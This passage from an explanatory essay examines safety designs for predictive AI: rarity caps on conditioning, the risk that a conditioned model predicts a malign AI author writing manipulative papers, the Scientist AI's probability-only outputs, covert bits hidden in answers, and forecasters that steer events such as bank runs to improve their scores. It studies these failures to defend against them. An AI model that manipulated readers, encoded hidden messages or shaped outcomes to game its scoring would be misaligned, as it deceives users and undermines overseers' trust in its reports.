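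Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better at the goal. In the example with three plans, conditioning on success makes an action at most about seven times likelier and succeeds 28% of the time, while a quantilizer with the same limit succeeds 41% of the time. So a rarity cap doesn't prevent planning, because a user who words the condition well can get a better plan within the cap than someone who simply asks what preceded success.

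*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is safe even if you can't tell which apple is rotten. It also raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. A predictor trained on human records is only a partial solution, because people mostly behave safely in familiar situations, but their records contain little evidence of how they would behave with much more powerful technology.

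MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value, and in repeated games. Repeated games matter more for a query filter because each choice from the top tenth can make an action up to ten times likelier, and these factors can multiply. Nine successive choices can make a sequence of actions up to a billion times likelier. An effective rarity cap would therefore need a budget for a whole series of related queries, and the software would have to identify which queries were related.

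An agent that only needs a good enough result might get it by building a second agent that pursues the best possible result. MIRI notes that a quantilizer avoids this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. Delegation becomes more likely under that distribution as people hand more of their work to AI agents.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimisation for a more practical reason. According to the report, these limits are unlikely to be worthwhile because they restrict all of an agent's planning and so greatly reduce its performance. This argument is about agents, but it probably applies to predictors too. A cap strict enough to exclude strange, dangerous answers would also exclude many that are strange but brilliant.

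### Conditioning as a way to get useful work

Hubinger and colleagues propose nearly the opposite of a ban, which is to get useful work from a large language model by choosing the conditions carefully. They regard the model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world. In 2023 they considered careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such models.

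For example, they asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to continue a document entitled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It wrote that there was no single solution and described what one might involve. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model at least appeared to attempt a solution. The added condition had changed the kind of author whose work the model was predicting.

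The example also shows that the user can condition only on what a document contains, not on whether it is right. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. Conditioning on the camera still showing the diamond tomorrow does not rule out that a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture in front of the lens. Similarly, "experts have endorsed this solution" could be true of a correct solution or a very persuasive wrong one.

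### When the likeliest author is a dangerous AI

The main worry in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is that a model asked for highly capable work may predict what a malign AI would write. An exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 was most likely played by exceptional human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, if a user asks for research beyond what people could plausibly do, an accurate predictor will infer that an AI did it and predict what that AI would write. If that AI is malign, the user may receive a paper designed to deceive its readers.

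Hubinger and colleagues argue that a full solution to AI alignment is very improbable within a year by ordinary means, so a predictor conditioned on one could explain it by another improbable route, even one that may seem absurd, such as an AI in an imagined world writing papers to manipulate people in the real one. This could be dangerous even if the predictor isn't superintelligent, just as it would be unwise to follow the advice of a person of ordinary ability who was doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence.

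The rarity bound shows how fast the danger grows as conditions get rarer. Suppose the "action" is the presence of a manipulative AI, to which the predictor gives a prior probability of one in 1,000. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a post written under Hubinger's mentorship, assumes that such an AI knows which conditions people will use and can make any of them come true. The condition would then hold with probability one if the AI were present, so conditioning on it would raise the probability of the AI's presence by the full factor that the bound allows.

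| Probability of the condition if there is no manipulative AI | Probability of a manipulative AI, given the condition |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% |

From this reasoning, the post concludes that a condition should never be less probable than the prior odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds that some other strategy would succeed. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and the alternative has odds of 1 to 4, the limit is one in 4,000. At that limit, the odds of a manipulated answer are 4 to 1, the same as the odds that the alternative fails, so the query is no longer worth the risk. The post adds that nobody should need to go near this limit, because doing so would require extraordinary confidence in the estimates.

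The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the AI can and will satisfy any condition. If only one in 100 such AIs would do so, the prior effectively falls from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, and much less probable conditions become acceptable. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the limit on how improbable a condition can be. The general argument still holds because the limit never falls to zero, but nobody knows where the limit is, and it depends on the predictor's beliefs about AI, not the user's.

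Several of the proposed remedies try to make a dangerous AI less probable. The chip-factory disaster and the nuclear war do this, but such conditions are themselves improbable and so use up some of the allowance. They also cannot rule out an AI that already exists and could fake the news of a disaster. Training only on older text would make the predictor continue from a time when a hidden superintelligence was less plausible, but it would lose all the recent data. Removing AI-written text from the training data might train the predictor never to predict an AI author. However, a few missed texts could undo this, and a malign AI could get people to write what it wanted.

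Other remedies limit how much each query asks for. A user could divide a research problem into parts and ask about each separately, so that no single query assumes an improbable amount of progress. Feeding each answer into the next query would defeat the purpose, because later queries would then assume that a year's research had appeared overnight, which is less probable than the same research appearing over a year. Even with separate queries, the risk accumulates. If each has an independent probability p of predicting a malign AI, a user should expect to encounter one after about 1/p queries. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest trying conditions in order from most to least probable and stopping once the answers no longer improve, since going further would add risk without producing better work.

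Hubinger and colleagues accept that careful conditioning has a limit. It might obtain anything that a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in about five years, but if a request goes beyond any conceivable human achievement, the predicted author is bound to be an AI. They hope that work within this limit would be enough to help make the next generation of systems safe. That hope has probably become harder to sustain since 2023, because AI systems have written much more of the available text, so even for a modest request there is now a fair chance that the predicted author is an AI. An AI author need not be malign, and they suggest adding a condition that developers used a relatively safe method to build their systems. But the user then has to know which methods are safe, which is much of what the research was supposed to find out.

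The Scientist AI is less exposed to this problem because it returns the probability of a statement and doesn't write the paper. An honest predictor asked whether a proposed solution is correct, given that experts have endorsed it, should allow for the possibility that someone deceived them. The risk returns if the user has the predictor rank candidate papers by how likely the experts are to endorse them, and then acts on the top-ranked one.

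### What the Scientist AI papers allow

The 2026 paper's definition of a query limits the length of both statements. The statement y is normally short, and the condition x is a list of requirements that must all hold, each of which may offer alternatives, as in "A or B". The paper gives "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" as an example of a valid statement, and the definition allows this statement, or one about a company's profits in 2030, to serve as the condition. It also lets designers choose which pairs of statements to include, so they could leave out a forbidden class of queries if they found a satisfactory way to describe it.

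Bengio and colleagues may have good reason not to use the simplest rule, which is to reject every mention of the future. The guardrail has to estimate the harm that would follow from a future action, so that rule would disable one of the design's main protections. Their safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse by people, but in 2025 they warned that asking for a plan could cause trouble if the goal is hard to achieve within the safety rules, because the search may find a loophole. This is another effect of improbable conditions. If almost no honest plan both achieves the goal and follows the rules, plans that satisfy only the wording of the rules make up a larger share of those that remain.

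The papers are more definite about the need for a unique answer. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues said that their training objective has a single optimal solution, which the network should approach as it gets more computing power. The 2026 paper says the ideal answer is unique when the condition and the training data have a joint probability above zero. A contradictory condition makes that probability zero. If someone asks for the chance of rain given that a die showed both a six and an odd number, 10% and 90% are equally good answers, so a hidden preference could determine which one the network gives without making it less accurate.

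A ban on contradictory conditions is a rarity cap set at zero. It would rule out much less than a stricter cap, little apart from suppositions such as "suppose this false theorem were true", which mathematicians use in proofs by contradiction. But it is hard to enforce. The trained predictor always returns a number strictly between zero and one, so it will answer a contradictory query without any sign that the answer is arbitrary. Checking for contradictions in advance can also be hard. No known method can quickly decide, in every case, whether a list of requirements like those in x can all hold at once, and the paper does not assume that the predictor will infer everything that follows from its data.

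Conditions that are almost contradictory cause a different problem. They have a correct answer, but it may not be the one the user had in mind. Hubinger and colleagues consider asking a model trained on data up to 2022 to suppose that there was a nuclear war in 2020. The user wants to know how history would have gone, but the training data includes two years of ordinary news that contradict the condition. The model may treat the war as fiction, or infer that someone faked the news.

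## Does it help to output probabilities and never actions?

No simple rule separates safe questions from unsafe ones, so designers can also restrict the answers by letting the predictor output only probabilities, never actions.

### One correct number

The main argument for outputting only probabilities is that it leaves the system nothing to choose. Suppose a company asks a language model for a letter that will calm an angry customer. Thousands of letters would work equally well, and a model with a hidden preference could pick one that also sells her something she doesn't need. If the company instead asks how likely a particular letter is to calm her, only one number is right given the prior and the data, so a model that returns that number has no room to act on a hidden preference.

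Bengio and colleagues made this argument in 2025. Since more computing power should bring the network closer to the single best solution, they expect "hard safety guarantees" in the limit. By contrast, they cite evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. Their 2026 paper turns the argument into a requirement, that the training objective must be zero if every answer equals the posterior probability and above zero otherwise. A simple objective of this kind adds up the squared differences between the system's answers and the correct ones. If the correct answer is 0.70, answering 0.75 costs 0.0025, whoever might benefit from the higher number. (Nobody knows the correct answers in advance, so a real objective has to reach the same minimum indirectly.)

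On LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI risk, a commenter called raymond d objected to the 2025 paper. He argued that several theories of the world might fit the data equally well, and a very intelligent system could pick one and answer every question consistently with it. This objection doesn't apply to the ideal predictor, which averages over all the theories. If two theories have equal weight and give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the only right answer is 0.5. But a real network may settle on one theory, and the uniqueness argument doesn't determine which. Someone also has to choose the prior and collect the data, and Bengio and colleagues' safety argument doesn't cover the possibility that someone rigs either of them to steer events.

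### The chess classifier

The same commenter also questioned whether outputting probabilities differs from outputting actions. In the 2025 paper, a chess engine counts as goal-directed and an ordinary classifier does not. But a classifier could be trained to sort chess moves by quality. According to raymond d, it would become an agent only because people call its outputs "moves" rather than "classifications", without any change to the model.

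A short program can use a predictor to choose actions. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves. The program can query the predictor for P(White wins | do(White plays this move)) for each move and play the one with the highest probability. Every answer is the predictor's actual estimate, and no query conditions on winning, but the result is a chess player. The objection is right that printing "0.83" instead of "knight to f3" doesn't make a system safe.

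### Choosing in code that people can read

The designers can reply that the network now only rates the moves, and a line of ordinary code in the scaffold picks the one rated highest. An auditor can read that line and change it, for instance so that the program stops when every option looks dangerous. A network trained to output moves directly has no such line. The 2026 paper allows the scaffold to rank or veto answers only by explicit criteria that people have audited.

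This helps the auditor see what the code is looking for, but not which plan it will choose. The instruction "Pick the plan most likely to double profits" is easy to read, but the plan it selects may involve fraud. Any limits on harm then have to exclude that plan, and those limits rely on the predictor's own estimates.

Picking the plan with the highest estimate also favours plans that the predictor overrates. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a 50% chance of success, and the predictor's estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 66% on average, and it will be for the plan that the predictor overrates most. Estimates of harm have the same problem, so code that searches many plans for one that passes the guardrail is more likely to end up with a plan whose dangers the predictor has missed.

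Readable code is useful only where people write the choice down and let others inspect it, and often there is no code to audit. A doctor who asks for each drug's chance of curing a patient, and always prescribes the drug with the highest chance, follows the same procedure as the chess program. raymond d argued that any consistent causal link between an oracle's answers and the world makes it easy to build an agent by accident, and doubted that people could easily choose not to. ediz ucar, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, thought that someone would soon turn powerful oracles into agents even if their developers did not.

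### Actions that return as statements

The chess program has a list of legal moves to rate. Most problems don't have such a list, but the predictor can help supply one. It can assign a probability to the statement "An expert engineer would close valve 3 next", so a program can ask about every valve and learn the expert's likely action without requesting an action.

The same method can produce whole texts. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the surrounding software uses these probabilities to draw one at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Bengio and colleagues claim that these probabilities can in principle be recovered from any predictor that approximates its target well. For example, if a letter begins "Dear customer, we", the statement "the next word is 'regret'" is true if the letter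 continues in any of the ways that start with "regret". The statement is therefore equivalent to a very long list of possible letters joined by "or". The probabilities of all such statements, one for each possible token, are the same ones a language model would produce.

A programmer could do this with 17 queries per token, rather than the 100,000 that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens seems to need, by giving each token a binary number and asking for the digits one by one. Seventeen binary digits are enough for 131,072 tokens. A letter of 500 tokens would then take 8,500 queries.

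The claim is meant to show that the design loses none of a language model's abilities. The rewritten training data contain everything in the original text, plus information about who said what. Bengio and colleagues have not tested whether current training methods preserve these abilities. If the methods do, the predictor can also write a plan or a computer virus, one probability at a time, and banning action outputs will not prevent this.

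Restrictions on queries might help. Fornasiere and colleagues propose stopping the public from asking how an agent would behave, which would block the question about the engineer. Limiting the number of queries would also help, because 8,500 closely related questions should be easy to notice. Even without these restrictions, the predictor has one advantage over an ordinary language model. Text recovered in this way is a prediction of what some author would write, and a user can ask the predictor separately whether the text is true.

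### The Explainer

One component of the Scientist AI, the Explainer, generates text as part of its normal work. It proposes statements for the predictor to evaluate, and it can also propose a structure showing how they depend on one another. The system can average its answers over several sets of statements. During training, the predictor learns through the same process about facts that nobody has observed directly. If a query involves someone's claim, the Explainer has to include the statement that the claim is true among those it proposes.

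Suppose someone asks whether a bridge will carry a forty-tonne lorry, and the Explainer proposes "the steel has rusted". The predictor gives this a probability of 20%. It gives the bridge a 50% chance of holding if the steel has rusted and a 95% chance if it hasn't. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86. If the predictor's probabilities were all consistent, its direct answer would also be 86%, and averaging over any other statement would give the same result, so the Explainer could not influence the answer.

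But the designers include an Explainer because they expect direct answers to be less reliable. If the direct answer is 93%, the system will return 93% or 86% depending on whether the Explainer mentions rust. The Explainer can therefore influence the answer by selecting which statements the predictor judges, even if the predictor judges them all correctly.

The ban on outputs other than probabilities covers the predictor but not the whole system, which can also show users the Explainer's proposed statements as an explanation. Users may find a well-chosen explanation more persuasive than a bare number. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, "not an independent source of truth". They argue that training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent, which should catch many misleading arguments. It is less clear how training would catch an explanation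 that omits a relevant fact.

### The room that errors leave

The uniqueness argument applies to a perfectly trained network, but real networks make errors. Suppose a network's answers to 1,000 questions are each wrong by one percentage point, some too high and some too low. There are 2^1,000 such patterns of errors, and under the squared-difference objective they all have the same total loss, 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. In most patterns the errors look random, but some consistently make one supplier's products seem a little safer. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous patterns are extremely rare among networks with the same loss and that nothing in training favours them. A later section examines this argument.

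Information theory measures the room for hidden choices in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two options, and an answer with N possible values can carry up to log2(N) bits. A percentage rounded to a whole number has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to about 6.7 bits. A letter of 500 tokens can carry up to about 8,300 bits, although most of the possible sequences are gibberish. Replacing letters with percentages therefore removes most of that room.

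An accurate predictor has even less room to choose its answer. If it answers in whole percentages and must be within one point of the correct one, it has three options, or about 1.6 bits. Finer rounding gives it more options. In the 2026 paper, answers have a fixed number of binary digits, but the paper doesn't specify how many. With 16 digits, about 1,300 values lie within one percentage point of the correct answer, or more than 10 bits. Designers should therefore round answers as coarsely as they can, but a guardrail against catastrophes can't use whole percentages, because it has to distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in a million.

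The room to encode information also adds up over many answers. Twenty percentages that the system could set freely could encode a 28-letter message. But the number of bits is a poor guide to how much harm an answer can do. Answering "Is it safe to restart the reactor?" takes only one bit, and a wrong answer could do more harm than anything in a letter to a customer.

### A criterion that ignores labels

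If a rating can serve as a move, labeling an output a rating isn't enough to show that it is a report rather than a decision. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion of Bengio and colleagues' paper suggested looking at how the outputs depend on people's responses. A powerful agent is worrying because it selects outputs to cause certain outcomes even if people try to prevent them, so it changes its outputs when people change how they respond. An oracle that reports what is true gives the same answer however people intend to use it. The participant accepted that putting an oracle in a feedback loop with the world could still produce dangerous agency, but was much less worried about asking it for a plan.

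Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, had already proposed a formal definition along these lines. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may be just the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. By the same criterion, a single output is a decision if it would have been different had its effects been different.

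In their worked example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square with probability 90% and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way the rest of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, compared with 30% if it tries to go left. The mouse therefore tries to go right, as would a clockwork mouse that always turned right. But if an experimenter then puts the cheese mostly on the left, and the real mouse has enough trials to find this out, it will start going left, which is why its choice is a decision and the clockwork mouse's is not.

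A thermometer's reading is not a decision. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a drug whenever the reading is above 38°C. If the hospital replaced the drug with a cold bath, the thermometer would still show the same temperature.

The chess classifier is a harder case. If the surrounding program were changed to play the lowest-rated move, while the rules of chess stayed the same, the trained classifier would give the same ratings as before, so by this criterion its ratings are not decisions. That conclusion seems too easy, because the network has finished training and could not adapt in any case. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, so they also consider the process that created the system. If someone changed a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would behave as before, but designers who knew about the change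 would have built a different one. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when considered together with the process that created it.

Including the training process separates two chess classifiers whose ratings might be identical. Suppose developers train one on positions that grandmasters have graded. Its ratings would have been the same whichever move the program went on to play. They train the other by having the program play the top-rated move and rewarding the network for each win. If the program had played the lowest-rated move instead, the network would have learned to give the best moves the lowest ratings. The second classifier's ratings are therefore decisions, even if they match the first one's exactly. Because the label on an output doesn't show whether it is a decision, looking at how the ratings were produced is a better answer to raymond d than pointing to readable code.

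A program built around either classifier may still be an agent. If the program uses a general predictor and includes the rules of the game in each query, it will play differently when the rules change. The whole system then makes decisions, even though the predictor only outputs probabilities.

A forecaster who exaggerates the chance of a storm to sell umbrellas is making a decision, because he would have no reason to exaggerate if nobody listened. An honest forecaster who thinks the chance is 75% would announce 75% whether or not anyone listened. This test is harder to apply when a forecast changes the event it predicts, because the accurate number then depends on the forecast's effects.

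The criterion has other difficulties. Kenton and colleagues use causal models with extra variables called mechanisms, which represent things like the mouse's decision rule or the chance that the cheese is on the right. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that they never define what makes a variable a mechanism. A modeller can describe essentially the same situation with or without these variables, and the algorithm finds an agent in only one of the two descriptions, much as the verdict on the thermostat depends on whether its designers are included. For a predictor, the criterion also requires knowing what a different training run would have produced, which makes it hard to apply to a network that already exists.

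## Does scoring each answer on its own remove the reason to steer events?

Restricting a predictor's outputs limits what its answers can contain, but training might still give it a reason to influence events. Myopic scoring, which grades each answer on its own, is a defence against one such reason. Hubinger and colleagues include the same condition in their definition of a predictive model, which makes each output the best prediction it can and never chooses an early output to make later predictions easier.

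*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) includes a small test that illustrates the incentive removed by scoring each answer on its own, or myopic scoring. In every round, a program predicts two random numbers, A and B. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for B, A will be exactly zero in the next round, and so easy to predict. The score is the squared error, so predicting just over 0.5 for B adds about 0.25 to the expected error. If A's variance is 1, the same prediction reduces the expected error in the next round by 1. A program scored on its total error therefore does better by answering wrongly about B every time. Under myopic scoring, the wrong answer only worsens the program's score, because the easier prediction of A counts only towards the next round's score.

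Myopic scoring removes any gain from sacrificing one answer to improve later ones. However, a single forecast can still score better by influencing the event it is about.

### A forecast that can start a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast q of the chance that a bank will suffer a run this week. Some depositors react to the forecast, so the chance of a run after publication is 0.05 + 0.9q. If the paper announces 20%, the chance becomes 23%, and if it announces 80%, the chance becomes 77%. Only a forecast of 50% is still correct after people react to it, since 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5. Such a forecast is called a fixed point.

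Now score the forecast by its squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. If p is the chance of a run after publication, the expected error has two parts:

expected error = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (q − p)² measures how far the forecast is from the true chance of a run. The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the run is, and remains even when the forecast is exactly right.

| Forecast | Chance of a run after publication | (q − p)² | p(1 − p) | Expected error |
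|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 27.5% | 0.0006 | 0.1994 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 72.5% | 0.0006 | 0.1994 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

The honest forecast gets the worst score. Its expected squared error is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the event. Normally a forecaster can't change p, so it can reduce its error only by being accurate. Here the forecast itself changes p, and a forecaster can cut its error by four-fifths by announcing 0% or 100% and pushing depositors towards one extreme. Myopic scoring, which scores each answer on its own, doesn't remove this incentive, because the incentive exists even when there is only one answer.

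An auditor would probably not notice a problem. Runs would follow only 5% of the forecaster's 0% announcements, and its average error would be much lower than an honest rival's. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that actively shape the data and still make predictions "computationally indistinguishable" from the true outcomes, meaning roughly that no feasible test can tell them apart. A good record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has not influenced events.

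In this example, announcing 0% and announcing 100% score equally well, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the forecast under which the bank is likely to survive. Adding one percentage point to the chance of a run breaks the tie. If the chance is 0.06 + 0.9q, announcing a certain run has an expected error of 0.04 and announcing no run has one of 0.06, so the forecast that scores best also makes the bank's ruin almost certain.

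The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, doesn't solve the problem either. It gives an infinite penalty if an event forecast at 0% happens, so nobody would announce exactly 0%. But in the original example, the best-scoring forecasts are about 1.3% and 98.7%, and after a forecast of 1.3% the chance of a run would be about 6%.

### Why a different score doesn't fix it

A prediction is performative if releasing it changes the probability of what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two properties of such predictions. A prediction is performatively stable if it is the best prediction for the data that result from releasing it. It is performatively optimal if no other prediction would have a lower error when each is scored on the data that result from its own release. In the bank example, 50% is stable, while 0%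 and 100% are optimal. The two properties coincide when predictions have no effects, but they generally differ.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can have far larger losses than necessary. They develop algorithms that seek the optimum instead, minimising the loss with the model's own influence included. This makes sense for a company whose loss measures what it wants. But these algorithms would train a predictor to use its influence to lower its loss, which designers are trying to avoid if they want a predictor that pursues no goals.

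A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its true belief, provided that the report does not affect the outcome. Squared error and the logarithmic score are both proper. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked whether some other proper rule would still reward honesty when the report does affect the outcome, and concluded that, for the most part, none would.

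The reason is that, under these rules, an honest forecaster's expected score is lowest at some probability and rises on either side, because near-certain events are easier to predict. Slightly exaggerating an honest forecast loses very little accuracy, since the loss grows with the square of the exaggeration. The gain from making the event more predictable grows in direct proportion to the exaggeration, so if the exaggeration is small enough, the gain is usually larger than the loss.

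Even a weak influence on an event can make a dishonest forecast score best. Suppose the chance of the event is 0.56 + 0.2q, where q is the forecast, so raising the forecast by ten points raises the chance by two. The honest forecast is 70%, but the forecast with the best expected score under squared error is about 77%, which makes the true chance about 71%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no event scored by squared error, the best-scoring forecast can differ from the true chance by at most the strength of the influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. Here that limit is 0.2 × 27 points, or about five points, and the example reaches it.

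They also prove that this is the normal case. For every strictly proper scoring rule and every honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a situation in which the world dampens the forecast's influence and that forecast is the only fixed point, yet another forecast scores better. If the relationship between forecast and event is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the probability that such an honest forecast gets the best score is zero.

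For yes-or-no events, if the designer knows an upper limit on the forecast's influence, a specially built score can bring the best report as close as desired to a fixed point. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously across the range of probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half, and they prove that any score with the same guarantee has this defect. A network trained on such a score might be much worse at predicting probabilities near one-half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the remaining error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper rules can reward manipulation and, for a particular model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits, constructed a simple class of scores that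 discourages it.

To gauge the size of the problem, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes, with 1,000 randomly generated relationships between forecast and outcome. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities and 0.15 away from the honest forecast, measured as the straight-line distance between lists of five probabilities. Every outcome in these simplified simulations depends on the forecast, so they provide little evidence about how often a real predictor would have an incentive to forecast dishonestly.

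### What training would find

These results all concern a forecaster that accounts for its own influence when choosing its forecast. In ordinary training, developers usually collect outcomes, fit the predictor to them as if they were fixed, release it, and repeat the process with new outcomes. If the bank forecast starts at 20%, runs occur 23% of the time, so the next version forecasts 23% and the one after that about 26%. Each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 50%, so this procedure approaches the honest forecast of 50%, even though it uses the same score that rewards an extreme forecast when the forecaster accounts for its influence.

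Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures reach or approach fixed points under suitable conditions. These include repeated retraining, a version of gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps), and prediction markets in which each trader has little weight. Each step adjusts the forecast while holding the outcome probabilities fixed, so no step rewards changing those probabilities.

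A fixed point can still be a bad result. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, the curve relating forecast to outcome has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Retraining from a forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and retraining from above 60% leads to 90%, so whether the bank is likely to survive depends on where training happened to start. They argue that this could be safer than a predictor that selects among fixed points for a purpose. That seems right, but it doesn't help depositors if training starts on the side that leads to the bank's likely failure.

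The protection also depends on nothing else in the development process rewarding influence. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which steering could arise without anyone training for it:

- The network might learn to search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score.
- Developers or markets might select among finished systems by their results.
- A network trained only on historical data might behave differently once its answers start to have effects.
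- Developers might one day build powerful models by a method other than gradient-based updates.

The score is the same whether or not a network learns to search, so it is hard to rule out search by looking at the score. Selection by results is easier to study.

### Selection between versions

Suppose twenty towns each have a bank like the one above and a slightly different version of the predictor, trained only on past records. After a year, the developer replaces the other versions with copies of those that had the lowest errors. Versions that happened to announce extreme probabilities will have lower errors than those that announced 50%, so they will spread. The developer's selection therefore favours versions that steer events, even though none of them learned to do so.

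The main experiments by Krueger and colleagues tested a longer-term form of the same problem. They used population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the procedure replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The inner loop is each learner's own training, which uses only its current score, and the outer loop is the selection between learners.

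One of their tests was the task of predicting A and B. In the other, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses half a point now but adds a whole point in the next round, so a learner that always cooperates gets half a point more per round than one that always defects. Defecting still scores higher in any single round, so a myopic learner should defect every time.

In both tests, the learners often sacrificed present performance under population-based training with large populations, but almost never did without the outer loop. Larger populations made this worse because they were more likely to contain an unusually far-sighted learner for the outer loop to copy. Shorter intervals also made it worse because they gave the outer loop more chances to act.

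It happened even when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues think this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is already collecting the extra point and selection on present reward favors it. A similar effect appeared without an outer loop in Q-learning, a standard algorithm, which they had set to value only the present reward. It learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. They had to choose a special starting state to get this result, so it is better evidence that myopia can fail than of how often it would.

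The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner then gains no advantage by cooperating, because the resulting point goes to whichever learner arrives next. Far-sighted behaviour fell nearly to the level seen without an outer loop, although small populations with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping worked less well in a simulation of news recommendation, where showing people an article increased their interest in similar ones, and people who disliked what they saw used the service less. The recommender's only task was to predict clicks. Across 20 trials, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed people's interests more and narrowed the audience faster. When compared at equal accuracy, it produced extra change only above 60%, which suggests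 that only fairly capable predictors learned to improve their predictions by changing the audience. Context swapping made no significant difference to these effects. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the audience become different over time, so a good recommendation in one is no longer good in another.

These systems are tiny, and their environments were built to include an incentive to steer events. But the mechanism needs only a developer who compares versions by how well they perform in use, as developers naturally do. Myopic scoring therefore has to apply to the choice of settings and saved versions as well as to the loss. The Scientist AI design goes further and bans every training signal that depends on the effects of released answers.

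### Forecasters in competition

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each way people might respond. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a Covid-19 example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. If officials impose social distancing whenever a forecast says that many cases are more likely than not, and distancing always prevents them, no single forecast of cases can be correct. But "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever officials do. They prove that if one knows only which variables affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the conditions it specifies.

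A correct answer may exist even if the score doesn't reward it, as a case from Hudson shows. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A single forecast above 70% makes the risk 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%, so no single forecast is correct. The forecast with the lowest expected error is exactly 70%, which is just low enough that the patient doesn't get the extra care.

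Suppose the hospital instead asks for one forecast with the care and one without, and the honest answers are 20% and 90%. The hospital treats the patient, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the forecaster falsely says that the care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds it. The 90% forecast is then correct, the expected error falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and nobody tests the 95% forecast. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with one forecaster, no score that treats all outcomes alike can rule out a reward for lying if the decision-maker always chooses the action that looks best in the forecasts.

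Hudson's solution uses two or more forecasters. Each forecaster's final score is its own accuracy score minus the average accuracy score of the others, so the final scores always add up to zero. For each action, the decision-maker considers only the most favourable forecast, then chooses the action whose forecast is best.

Suppose two forecasters both tell the lie about the hospital's care. The patient goes untreated, and their forecasts of 90% are equally good, so each scores zero. If one of them switches to the truth, the hospital sees a forecast of 20% with care and treats the patient. The truthful forecaster's expected error is 0.16, and the liar's is (0.95 − 0.20)² + 0.16 = 0.72, so the truthful forecaster wins by 0.56. The unpredictability of the patient's survival adds 0.16 to both errors and cancels out. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by pushing the hospital towards a more predictable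 option, because its rivals would gain just as much.

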